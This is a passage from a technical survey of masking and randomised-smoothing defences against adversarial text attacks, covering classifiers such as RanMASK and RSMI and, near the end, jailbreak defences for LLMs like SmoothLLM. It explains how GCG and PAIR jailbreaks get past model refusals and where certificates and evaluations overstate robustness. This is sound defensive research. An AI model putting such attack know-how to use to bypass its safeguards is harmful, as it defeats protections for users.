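A classifier can also become overconfident by accident, which makes it look more robust than it is. One form of adversarial training, which Raina and colleagues adapted from image classification, appeared to raise robust accuracy under TextFooler to 56.5%. But a step in the training had made the classifier overconfident, and rescaling its scores lowered the figure to 18.4%, almost the same as with no defence. Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores in every robustness test. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same problem in image classifiers trained on voting data, where near-certain outputs made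 robustness to gradient-based attacks look higher than it was.

If the base classifier gives all 100 masked copies the same label, the vote shares are 100% and 0%, and rescaling them cannot recover how far ahead that label was on each copy. The tester needs the classifier's raw scores for that.

### When hiding the scores is a real advantage

A public service often returns only a label. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, note that real attackers have access to labels more often than to probabilities. An attacker who sees only labels needs a decision-based attack, which has much less information to use. Zeng and colleagues therefore believe that voting will greatly improve protection in deployed systems, even though they advise against using it to compare defences.

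This advantage comes mainly from what the service reveals. A logit ensemble or an undefended classifier that returned only labels would also block score-based attacks. Voting helps when the service also returns a confidence figure, because a vote share gives an attacker less information than an averaged score.

Hiding the classifier's scores does not stop a determined attacker, as Papernot and colleagues also found. Adversarial examples made for one classifier often fool another, so an attacker can prepare them on a substitute model. Masking defences usually start from public networks such as RoBERTa, so a reasonable substitute is easy to obtain.

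Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *CERT-ED*. They collected altered texts that had fooled an undefended RoBERTa classifier and submitted them to the smoothed classifiers. CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK in 18 of 25 comparisons. Flat scores can't distort this test, because the search for altered texts never uses the defended classifier. But the texts also aren't tailored to the defence, so an attacker who knew about the random copies might do better.

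### The 2021 benchmark and a cheaper rival

Published robust accuracies are hard to compare because the attack settings differ. Undefended BERT scored 5.6% under TextFooler on AG News in the RanMASK article, but 19.1% in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, probably because the benchmark restricted the attack more tightly.

The benchmark tested ten existing defences and a new one under the same limits. Besides the caps of 30% and 10% on changed words, each altered text had to score at least 0.84 for similarity to the original. The attack could try at most 50 substitutes per word and make at most 50 times as many queries as the text's length, or about 2,200 for an average news item. All ensembles averaged logits over 100 copies on AG News and 16 on IMDB.

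Li and colleagues also prevented defenders from using the attacker's synonym list. SAFER's robust accuracy under TextFooler was 46.6% with access to that list and 31.8% without it.

The new defence was FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training. During training, FreeLB, the method it builds on, shifts the numbers that represent each word in the direction that most increases the network's error. The network then learns to label the shifted versions correctly. FreeLB keeps the total shift small, whereas FreeLB++ removes this limit and takes more steps. Training becomes more expensive, but the finished classifier runs only once per text. The main results, with attacks on 1,000 texts from each dataset, were:

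| Classifier | AG News: clean | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
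| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

Under TextFooler, FreeLB++ beats RanMASK by 13.6 points on AG News and 23.3 on IMDB, with higher clean accuracy and a small fraction of the computation per text. FreeLB++ also leads on AG News when RanMASK uses votes instead of logits, since RanMASK at 90% masking reached only 47.9% with votes. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK leads FreeLB++ by 7.7 points on AG News. FreeLB++ does slightly worse in that test than the original FreeLB, so its extra training steps did not help against every attack.

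The comparison has some weaknesses. Li and colleagues were testing their own method and chose the number of training steps that gave it the highest accuracy under attack, but they took the other defences' settings from the original papers. RanMASK's predictions were also less stable on IMDB, where it used only 16 copies. However, three of the researchers had also developed RanMASK, so they had little reason to make it look bad. The 2023 RanMASK journal article compares the method with FreeLB but not FreeLB++, although the benchmark had appeared two years earlier.

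All the attacks in the benchmark search greedily, one word at a time. Li and colleagues also tried attacks that search over combinations of changes, but these were very slow and performed poorly within the query limit. FreeLB++ has no certificate, so its results show only how it fares against the attacks tested. For a defender who doesn't need a proof, these results are still a strong argument against processing 100 copies per query.

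### How a slow classifier can look robust

In their attack tests for *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues gave each attack ten minutes and counted unfinished attacks as failures. This favours slow classifiers, because an attack makes fewer queries before time runs out. CERT-ED is about three times as fast as RanMASK, so an attack on it can make up to three times as many queries in the same time.

On AG News, Clare, an attack that can insert words as well as replace them, made an average of 4,253 queries per item against RanMASK and 8,891 against CERT-ED. RanMASK's robust accuracy was 77.3% and CERT-ED's was 67.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute CERT-ED's weaker results under this attack to the larger number of queries. Under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on all five datasets, even though these attacks also made more queries against it.

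On SatNews, which has the longest texts, every Clare attack on the two smoothed classifiers ran out of time. The classifiers' robust accuracies therefore equal their clean accuracies, 91.2% for RanMASK and 93.2% for CERT-ED. Counting the unfinished attacks as successes would put both at 0%, so the test doesn't show how well either classifier would resist a completed attack.

At measured speeds, a RanMASK prediction from 100 copies takes about 0.36 seconds on a SatNews text, so an attack can make roughly 1,700 queries in ten minutes. Ranking the words by deleting each in turn would take about 385 queries on an average text, before the attack tries any substitutions.

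The time limit probably affects other results too. On IMDB, TextFooler averaged 302 seconds per review against RanMASK, half the limit, and many attacks may therefore have timed out. A tester could avoid this problem by limiting queries instead of time and by reporting unfinished attacks separately.

Slowness gives some protection in practice if a service charges for queries or restricts their number. But those measures would also protect a fast classifier, and a patient attacker, or one with more hardware, is not bound by a ten-minute limit.

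### Testing a defence that uses randomness

Misleading attack tests appeared earlier in research on image classifiers. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) traces the current standards to a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which showed that a family of defences seemed robust only because the tests were faulty. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made it a requirement to use attacks adapted to the defence, called adaptive or defence-aware attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on protecting Google's Gemini language model from instructions hidden in the material it processes, concludes that many academic evaluations still use attacks that ignore the defence, and so risk overstating security.

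The tests of RanMASK are weak by this standard because they use TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which all predate RanMASK and take no account of masking. Using logits removes one obstacle for these attacks but does not adapt them to the defence. The published robust accuracies are therefore likely to be too high, even for the logit ensemble.

Randomness also complicates attack tests because the same text can get a different score each time. Recent work on images suggests that randomness often hinders the test more than it would a well-prepared attacker. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), several randomised defences lost much of their protection once the attack accounted for the randomness, although the paper's own method held up better. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) argues that randomised defences mainly add variance, which an attacker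 can reduce, and reports the worst result from several defence-aware attacks as its main result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) warns that attacks that ignore randomness overstate robustness, and reports several kinds of test, including attacks of increasing strength and adversarial examples made for other networks.

Randomness can help an attacker who submits the same text repeatedly. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "nag factor". If a classifier labels an altered text correctly with probability *p*, the chance of doing so *N* times in a row is *p*^*N*. Suppose the right label gets 55% of the votes on average against a single rival, and a coin toss settles ties. It then wins a vote of 100 masked copies about 84% of the time, but wins ten such votes in a row only about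 18% of the time. With 1,000 copies per vote, the attacker's chance of getting a wrong label in ten attempts falls below 1%. An attack test that submits each altered text only once does not measure this risk.

Lucas and colleagues recommend also testing a version of the defence that uses the same random choices for every prediction. In their test of randomised smoothing on images, the two versions were about equally robust once each prediction used five or more noisy copies of the image. The protection therefore came from combining several copies, and unpredictability added almost nothing. For RanMASK, the equivalent would be to use the same 100 masks for every prediction, which would make the attack's scores repeatable.

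A fixed set of masks is useful for testing, but a defender who deployed it would lose the certificate. The proof requires a fresh random sample of masks for each text, and an attacker who knew the fixed masks could target words that unusually many of them leave visible.

Even a careful attack test may leave a wide range of possible values for a defence's true robustness. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined random masking and similar defences in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* and concluded that current attacks miss many adversarial texts. The robust accuracies measured with these attacks are therefore only loose upper bounds, so Chen and colleagues argue that these defences also need a certified lower bound.

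## Defences that keep the masks and drop the guarantee

Zeng and colleagues also tried a version of RanMASK that their proof doesn't cover, to get better results against attacks on SST-2. Instead of choosing masks uniformly, this version uses a BERT-based language model to estimate how likely each word is in its context. It masks unlikely words more often because an attacker's substitute or misspelling tends to look out of place.

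| SST-2 classifier (RoBERTa) | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
| RanMASK at 30%, uniform masks, votes | 92.7% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 27.5% |
| RanMASK at 30%, guided masks, votes | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 41.7% |

Guided masking nearly doubled robust accuracy under TextFooler and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It helped most against DeepWordBug, whose misspellings are easy for a language model to detect. On sentences of up to ten words, uniform masking did worse than no defence under both BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, while guided masking did better than no defence by 2 points under BERT-Attack and 16 points under DeepWordBug.

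The guided version has no certificate, because the proof requires masks that do not depend on the words. This loses nothing at 30% masking, where a vote cannot certify even one change. The size of the gain is less certain, because Zeng and colleagues tested guided masks only with votes. Guided masks probably resemble each other more than uniform ones do, which would make the votes more one-sided. One-sided votes can stall a score-based attack without making the classifier any harder to fool.

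### RSMI: noise in the network and masks on influential words

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) describes RSMI, a method that combines random noise with masking. Each time the network runs, RSMI adds noise to the output of three or four layers. It also masks the two to four words in each text that influence the prediction most.

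To find those words, the program calculates how sharply the network's error would change if the numbers representing each word moved slightly. It then classifies the text in two steps:

1. It masks the most influential words and runs the network five times, with fresh noise each time. If the five labels agree clearly enough, it returns the winner. With the published settings, this appears to require all five to agree.
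2. Otherwise it makes 50 new copies, each with a random selection of the influential words masked, and combines their results.

Moon and colleagues expect most clean texts to stop after the first step and attacked texts to go on to the second. On a question-answering dataset, prediction took 3.5 times as long as with an undefended classifier.

With RoBERTa on IMDB, RSMI raised robust accuracy under TextFooler from 0.5% to 73.4%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93%. The 73.4% is from the best of three training runs, and the average was 71.0%. On AG News, robust accuracy rose from 23.9% to 74.1%. Without masks, the trained classifier still reached 47.0% on IMDB and 66.4% on AG News, so most of the improvement comes from the noise and the training. Moon and colleagues left FreeLB++ out of their comparison because users had reported trouble reproducing its results.

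RSMI comes with a theorem that the label cannot change while the numbers representing the text stay within a certain distance of their original values. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees an attacked text will stay within that distance, and describe their study as "limited to empirical validation". Substituting a single word may move the numbers too far for the theorem to apply. The theorem also covers only the noise, not the masks, which the deployed program chooses based on the text.

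The printed formula has a further problem. For noise of strength *σ* added directly to the input, Cohen and colleagues had proved a radius of

(*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*)),

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of the top two labels and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the same situation, RSMI's theorem has 1/(2*σ*) where the earlier formula has *σ*/2, so weaker noise would give a larger guarantee. Take a classifier that answers "positive" whenever a single number is above zero, and give it the input 1. The true distance to a different label is 1, and the earlier formula gives exactly that. With *σ* at 0.4, RSMI's formula gives 6.25. The attack results do not depend on the theorem, but nobody should read the formula as a certificate.

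### Why random masks did worse with more copies

Moon and colleagues tested whether the choice of words to mask matters. They removed the noise and the two-step procedure, then compared masking influential words with masking random ones. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

| Words masked | Random, 1 copy | Random, 5 copies | Random, 50 copies | Most influential words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
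| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 96.3% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 86.3% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 86.3% | 96.3% | 80.7% |

Random masking did best with a single copy and got worse with every increase in the number of copies. If more copies made the classifier itself more robust, the results should have improved instead. A single random copy gives a different score each time, which disrupts an attack that ranks words by small changes in the score. Averaging over 50 copies removes most of this noise, and the attack works again. Moon and colleagues conclude that the protection came "largely from attack obfuscation rather than improving the model's robustness".

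The experiment masks at most five words, so it is weak evidence about masking 90% of a text. With BERT on AG News, RanMASK at 90% had a robust accuracy of 47.3% under TextFooler when it averaged over 100 masked copies, compared with 5.6% with no defence. After that much averaging, unstable scores are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

The same suspicion applies to RSMI. Its two-step procedure raised robust accuracy from 64% to 74.1%. Moon and colleagues attribute the gain to the attack having more difficulty finding the best direction for its changes, which is also obfuscation. In their attack tests, they replaced votes with averaged logits in the second step to avoid a false impression of robustness, but they describe no such change to the first step. If the first step still returned vote counts, its score would not change until one of the five runs changed its label.

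They also ran RSMI 1,000 more times on altered texts that had fooled it, and in each run it labelled most of them correctly. Many of these attacks had therefore succeeded partly by luck, and an attacker who can resubmit a text gets more chances to succeed.

### UMPS: repairing the text before classifying it

Ge, Hu and Zhao (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy NLP*, use masks only to correct misspellings. Their defence, UMPS, relies on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text. They generated 20,981 adversarial examples with five attacks, and average perplexity rose in every combination of attack, dataset and classifier. When TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word substitutions, attacked BERT, average perplexity rose from 324 to 1,087 on SST-2 and from 86 to 219 on IMDB. The clean SST-2 sentences were thus more perplexing on average than the attacked IMDB reviews,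 so a fixed threshold would work badly. UMPS instead compares different versions of the same text:

1. It masks every word that is missing from its vocabulary, such as "flim". RoBERTa suggests eight words for the gap, and the program picks the one spelt most like the original, here "film".
2. It finds the tenth of the words that influence the prediction most. For each, it looks up synonyms in WordNet, a dictionary database, and chooses the one that gives the sentence the lowest perplexity.
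3. The unmodified classifier labels the repaired text.

Clean texts go through the same steps, so "sustain" may become "support". With BERT on SST-2, clean accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.6%, while accuracy on attacked texts rose from 28.1% to 83.1% for TextBugger and from 33.5% to 82.3% for PWWS, a synonym attack. PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, where UMPS also looks for the original words, so this test favours the defence, as SAFER's shared synonym table did.

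Ge and colleagues criticise defences based on randomised smoothing for "costly computation and strong constraints". UMPS classifies each text only once at the end, but it finds influential words with integrated gradients, which by default takes 100 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The language model must then score a whole sentence for every candidate synonym. Ge and colleagues report no timings, but this is at least as much work as classifying the 100 copies that RanMASK used in attack tests.

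### Defensive Dual Masking: one copy and one pass

The design that needs the least computation classifies a single masked copy. It grew out of MI4D, from Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *[MASK] Insertion*, which inserts extra mask tokens into texts during training and use but leaves the attacker's words in place. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, changed the procedure during use so that the masks replace suspicious words.

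In training, the program adds mask tokens at the start of each text, up to 20% of its length, and leaves all the original words visible. In use, it masks the 20% of words in the incoming text that are rarest in the training data, based on earlier findings that attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. The network then labels the masked text in one pass.

The paper's example also shows where the method can fail. An attacker changes four words of a film review, including "never" to "mever" and "autobiography" to "autobigraphy". The program masks three of the four and the harmless word "her", but leaves "autobigraphy" visible. On SST-2 under TextFooler, the frequency rule caught 69% of the changed words, leaving about one per sentence visible. On AG News it caught 92%.

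With BERT, clean accuracy was 91.9% on SST-2 and 92.8% on AG News, about the same as without a defence. Accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler rose from 4.6% to 63.3% on SST-2 and from 19.1% to 82.3% on AG News. The mask token matters little. Accuracy on AG News was 85.7% with the padding token in its place, so the benefit seems to come from removing the suspicious words.

A better detector improves the results but takes more computation. When Yang and colleagues picked suspicious words with a masked language model instead of word frequency, accuracy on AG News rose from 82.3% to 88.7%. That detector masks words one by one, so a 43-word item needs dozens of extra passes. Its developers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, acknowledge the "significant computational overhead" in *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) and use gradients to skip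 words that are unlikely to matter.

Yang and colleagues also present a theorem and speak of "defense guarantees", but the theorem does not certify that any particular text will keep its label. It assumes that the network's summary of a text is equally likely to fall anywhere among the points that represent its words. Under some further conditions, masking the attacker's word then brings the summary closer, *on average*, to that of the original text than leaving the word in. The theorem also assumes that the program has found the right word.

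### Attack texts made in advance

An accuracy of 82.3% under TextFooler almost certainly comes from a different kind of test than the 37.9% that Yang and colleagues list for RanMASK on AG News, so the large gap between the two figures may be misleading. In RanMASK's tests, the attack queried the defended classifier and kept changing words until the predicted label changed. Yang and colleagues say they selected 1,000 samples "that were successfully attacked", which suggests a fixed set of altered texts.

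Their word counts support this. They tested three detectors against four attacks on four datasets, and in 15 of the 16 pairings of attack and dataset, the total number of changed words differs by no more than about two between detectors. Under TextFooler on SST-2, for example, the total is about 3,510 words in 1,000 sentences for each detector. An attack that had searched against each version separately would have stopped at different points. The accuracies in this comparison also appear in the main results, so the 82.3% probably measures how well the defence repairs texts that TextFooler had altered to fool some other classifier.

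Other repair methods have the same weakness. Ge and colleagues report how many successful attack texts UMPS restored, which implies that these attacks were also made before the defence ran. Mask-Defense, from *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), rewrites each text before classifying it. It reversed 75–80% of successful TextFooler attacks and left 98–99% of correctly classified clean sentences correct, but it ran only after 1,000 successful attack examples had been collected.

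An attacker who knew how Defensive Dual Masking works could choose substitutes at least as common as the words they replace. They could also plant a few rare but harmless words to use up the 20% of masks. The frequency rule always masks the same words in the same text, so the attacker could predict exactly which ones.

Rusert and Srinivasan (2022), in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, tested an adversary who knew about the defence. Their method, Sample Shielding, classifies samples of the incoming text and combines the results, without retraining the classifier. The attack success rate was at most 10%, with one exception. This is stronger evidence than a test on ready-made texts, but it covers only four attack programs.

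### Does the guarantee cost too much?

The reason defenders state most openly is computation. Yang and colleagues complain that earlier methods make several masked versions of each text, "leading to significant computational overhead". The table compares three defences with BERT on AG News, but the attack settings also differ, so the robust accuracies are only a rough guide.

| Defence | Runs of the classifier per text | Clean accuracy (undefended) | Under TextFooler | Did the attack query the defence? |
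|---|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK at 90%, logits | 100 | 91.3% (93.0%) | 47.3% | yes |
| RSMI | 5 or 55, plus a gradient calculation | 92.7% (93.9%) | 63.2% | yes |
| Defensive Dual Masking | 1 | 92.8% (92.8%) | 82.3% | apparently not |

For a service that handles millions of texts, running the model once per text instead of 100 or 1,000 times is certain to save a lot of computation. This argument for dropping the guarantee is weaker for RSMI and UMPS, because a unanimous vote of 20 copies is enough to certify four words in a 40-word text, and RSMI may use 55 runs on a difficult text without certifying anything.

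A second reason for dropping the guarantee is probably the loss of clean accuracy, though this is an inference. Certifying even one changed word requires a masking rate above 50%. On SST-2, RanMASK's clean accuracy was 84.3% at 60% masking, while Defensive Dual Masking kept 91.9% with a weaker base model. This is a good reason for sentiment in short texts, but it hardly applies to the spam emails that Huang and colleagues tested, where RanMASK was still 97.7% accurate with 90% of words masked.

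Small radii are probably another reason for dropping the guarantee, although none of these defenders gives them as one. According to Yang and colleagues, TextFooler changed an average of 3.5 words per text on SST-2, between 7 and 8 on AG News, and 15 on IMDB. RanMASK's median radii on these datasets are about 1, 4 and 2 words. A typical certificate therefore covers fewer changes than TextFooler needed against what was probably an undefended classifier. However, TextFooler does not look for the smallest possible change. A more careful attacker might succeed with fewer words, and a certificate would still rule out such attacks within its radius.

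Some attacks fall outside every masking certificate. TextBugger can insert a space into a word, which turns one word into two, so a guarantee that covers only substitutions no longer applies. But dropping the guarantee does not in itself protect against such attacks, and these defences have mostly been tested under the usual threat models. Moon and colleagues tested RSMI against word-substitution attacks rather than paraphrasing attacks because they considered them more effective and better at preserving meaning, so their results are no evidence that RSMI resists paraphrasing. Handling inserted and deleted words does not require dropping the guarantee, since CERT-ED offers a certificate that covers both.

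The freedom to mask words that look tampered with has the best experimental support. Yang and colleagues kept the classifier's training the same and masked 20% of the words in each attacked text, choosing either the rarest words or random ones. Under TextFooler, accuracy on SST-2 was 63.3% with the rarest words masked and 42.8% with random masks. The figures were 82.3% and 60.7% on AG News, and 76.3% and 44.7% on IMDB. These differences are large for the same number of masks, but they come from ready-made attack texts. They show that masking rare words finds the words TextFooler tends to choose, but an attacker who knows the rule need not choose those words.

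### MaskPure: a certificate and strong attack results

Some researchers aim for both certified and empirical robustness. *MaskPure* describes a defence that makes 11 copies of a text, masks a random 30% of each, and has a language model fill the gaps. An ordinary BERT classifier, with no special training, labels the refilled copies, and the program combines the results. Each prediction takes 11 runs of the gap-filling model and 11 of the classifier. *Masking and purifying inputs for blocking textual adversarial attacks* (2023) also combines repaired texts with a condition for certified robustness, and Liu and colleagues claim both kinds of robustness for search rankings.

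In MaskPure's tests the attack did query the defended classifier. The results on AG News depend heavily on what the program reports to it:

| What the program reports | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the copies' scores | 95.6% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Share of votes for each label | 95.6% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
| 100% for the winner, 0% for the rest | 95.7% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

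The output in the last row reveals only the label, so a score-based attack can't tell whether it is making progress until the label changes. Hiding the scores accounts for about 30 of the 84 points of accuracy under TextFooler. The 53.5% is the better measure of the defence, and it is still a strong result, since accuracy is 16.5% without the defence and clean accuracy barely drops with it. The IMDB tests used only 100 texts.

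The certificate doesn't apply to the version that produced these results, because 30% masking is too little to certify any change. The published radius of 1 at that rate probably has the same causes as RanMASK's inflated figures. At 60% and 70% masking, clean accuracy was 94.0% and 93.1%, and the true radius is at most one word instead of the reported two. MaskPure's attack tests did not include these rates. The paper's comparison with RanMASK also mixes settings, because it quotes attack results from a vote at 5% masking and certificates from rates of 40% to 90%.

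The proof can still hold when the gaps are refilled. If the masks hide every changed word, the original and altered texts produce the same masked copy, so a deterministic gap-filling model fills both in the same way. The defender can apply any other processing after the random masking, as long as the processing depends only on the masked copy.

This also leaves room for guided masking. A defender could mask words at random, then mask any suspicious words that remain in each copy, and the certificate would still hold. The proof fails only if the attacker's words can influence the random draw. This combined defence would still need many copies and a high masking rate, and the extra masks would leave the classifier even less to read. So avoiding many copies and heavy masking is a stronger reason to give up the guarantee than being able to target suspicious words.

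### No assurance against the next attack

Moon and colleagues acknowledge the risk of relying on attack tests. They write that earlier defences "have been typically broken by stronger attack algorithms", and that publishing RSMI may lead to attacks designed against it.

The accuracy of Defensive Dual Masking can vary considerably with the attack. It averaged 74.0% across four datasets under the four standard attacks, but fell to 61.7% when Yang and colleagues tried SemAttack, which searches for substitutes that keep the sentence's meaning and lie close to the original word in the network's representation. SemAttack could change at most five words per text, fewer than TextFooler changed on AG News or IMDB. Defensive Dual Masking sets no limit on how much further a stronger attack could lower accuracy.

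A valid certificate limits how much an attacker can achieve. At 90% masking on AG News, at least half the texts keep their correct label no matter which four words an attacker replaces or what the replacements are, subject to sampling error. RSMI, UMPS and Defensive Dual Masking provide no such proof for any text, even against one changed word.

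## Random copies as a defence for large language models

The classifiers described so far return a label after one pass through a fairly small network. A large language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a separate pass for each token. Many of these models are also available only as a paid service, so a defender often cannot retrain them to handle masked text.

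Voting over many full answers is very slow. *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Vicuna, an open chat model, took about 21 seconds per answer. At that speed, generating 5,000 answers one after another would take about 29 hours. RanMASK labelled 5,000 masked copies of a news item in 4 seconds.

Free-form answers are also hard to count because two of them rarely match word for word. The defender must first reduce each answer to a label such as "refused" or "complied", either by looking for phrases like "I'm sorry" or by using another language model to judge it.

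Most of the defences below are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Their tests mainly use two automated attacks. GCG adds a string of odd-looking tokens to the request, and PAIR has a second language model reword it.

### Repairing masked text before classifying it

Language models can also classify text if the prompt asks for a label. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, a 2023 preprint, points out that certified radii may be small in this case because the model has not been trained to label masked text. It proposes self-denoising, in which the same model repairs each masked copy before labelling it.

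Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested the method on Alpaca. At low masking rates, the model fills in the masked words. At rates of 70% or more, the program removes the mask tokens instead, because guessing so many words could change the meaning. The masking proof holds for either step.

With 500 copies per text and changes to up to 5% of the words, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News, apparently in relative terms. RanMASK also ran on Alpaca in this comparison, without its usual training on masked text. These results used masking rates of 70% or more, so the improvement came from removing mask tokens, not from filling gaps. When changes were limited to between 1% and 4% of the words on SST-2, the best masking rates were between 10% and 30%, which are too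 low to certify a text against even one changed word. Those limits allow less than one whole change in a 20-word sentence, so the results measure little more than clean accuracy.

The attack tests used 5% masking, a rate at which the model fills the gaps but a vote cannot certify anything. Under DeepWordBug, accuracy on AG News was 70.0% with self-denoising, 58.0% with RanMASK and 58.5% with no defence. The model is instructed to produce a natural sentence, so it may also have corrected some of the attack's misspellings. Filling the gaps requires a second model run for every copy, and Ji and colleagues list running time as the method's main limitation.

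### CluCERT: synonyms and clusters

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, avoid using the language model to fill gaps. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model ranks the words by importance, and the program keeps only the most important ones.
2. The program makes 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing randomly chosen words with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources.
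3. It groups the copies by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. The language model labels the remaining copies, and the program takes a vote and calculates a radius.

Processing 1,000 copies was about 6.8 times as fast as with self-denoising, mainly because looking up synonyms takes little time. The language model must still label up to 1,000 copies of each text. With ChatGPT-3.5 on AG News, the average certified radius was 3.51 words, compared with 3.08 for self-denoising and 2.78 for RanMASK.

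These radii are not valid certificates, for several reasons. One is that CluCERT's proof treats the copies made before and after an attack as identical, as if the changed word were masked. But the program chooses synonyms based on the word it is replacing, so if an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "polite", the copies contain synonyms of "polite" instead. SAFER's proof accounts for this difference.

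An attacker's change can also affect which copies end up in the largest cluster, and the proof does not bound this effect. The theorem assumes that clustering increases the top label's share of the votes. Wang and colleagues also reduce the worst-case deduction by a factor estimated from the overall vote share, so, like RanMASK, they replace a worst case with an average. The radius counts changes to the shortened text, but the attacker edits the full text and may influence which words the program keeps.

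The attack results do not depend on the proof. When Vicuna classified AG News texts, TextBugger succeeded against 29.8% of them with CluCERT as the defence, 34.4% with self-denoising and 47.1% with RanMASK.

### SmoothLLM and the assumption behind its guarantee

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses voting to defend against jailbreaks. The defence makes several copies of a prompt and randomly changes a share of the characters in each, often 10%. The language model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbroken. The defence then returns a random answer from the majority.

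SmoothLLM relies on the fact that the strings GCG adds to prompts often stop working after a few character changes. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of prompts with Vicuna and 52% with Llama 2. Using two copies with 10% of characters replaced cut these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and with more than six copies both could fall below 1%. PAIR's reworded requests are less sensitive to such changes, and SmoothLLM only halved their success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

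SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the added string is "*k*-unstable": the jailbreak works if fewer than *k* of the string's characters change, and always fails if *k* or more do. Let *α* be the probability that a random copy changes at least *k* of them. The probability that at least half of *N* copies resist the attack is then

Σ C(*N*, *t*) *α*^*t* (1 − *α*)^(*N* − *t*), summed from *t* = *N*/2 (rounded up) to *N*.

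The calculation is simple probability, but it describes only attacks with this property. Unlike a masking certificate, it doesn't apply to a string designed to survive character changes. Robey and colleagues call the assumption a simplifying one, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result with the same assumption. When tested, a version of GCG adapted to the defence did no better than the original, which is evidence of empirical robustness only.

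Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that a jailbreak always fails after *k* or more character changes, and found that it rarely holds on Vicuna and Llama 2. As more characters changed, the attack success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not reach zero. They therefore allow a small probability *ε* that the jailbreak still works after *k* or more changes, and estimate *ε* from measured success rates.

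In the main example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. In about 98% of copies, at least six of the attacker's characters are changed. With *ε* at 5%, each copy resists the attack with a probability of at least 0.93, and the formula gives a probability of about 2 in 100,000 that most of ten copies are jailbroken.

That figure is too optimistic, because the 5% is an average over many attack strings and the formula requires a limit for each one. Suppose 5% of strings still work after every change and the other 95% never do. The average is still 5%, but the first group defeats the vote however many copies the defender makes. The measured rates are consistent with such strings existing, since the fitted curve for random replacements on Llama 2 levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7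 billion parameters and assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence, so even a correct version of their bound would apply only to attacks like those they measured.

SmoothLLM usually needs at most 20 copies, far fewer than a masking certificate needs, but the model must answer each copy in full and each answer must be judged. The defence also lowers performance on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of physical common sense fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

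### The label can decide the result

If too many characters change, the model may reply that it does not understand the question. This reply is harmless but isn't a refusal. Robey and colleagues note that several judges count it as a jailbreak, which can make heavier changes look less effective.

Ji and colleagues compared defences on 50 harmful requests, using ten copies of each request, and counted a defence as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful. They also reported how often the model failed to understand the request. The table gives both figures at the heaviest setting, with 30% of the characters or words changed or hidden.

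| Attack and defence | Recognised as harmful | Not understood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 24% | 76% | 100% |
| GCG, RanMASK | 86% | 14% | 100% |
| GCG, self-denoising | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 50% | 18% | 68% |
| PAIR, RanMASK | 66% | 8% | 74% |
| PAIR, self-denoising | 68% | 0% | 68% |

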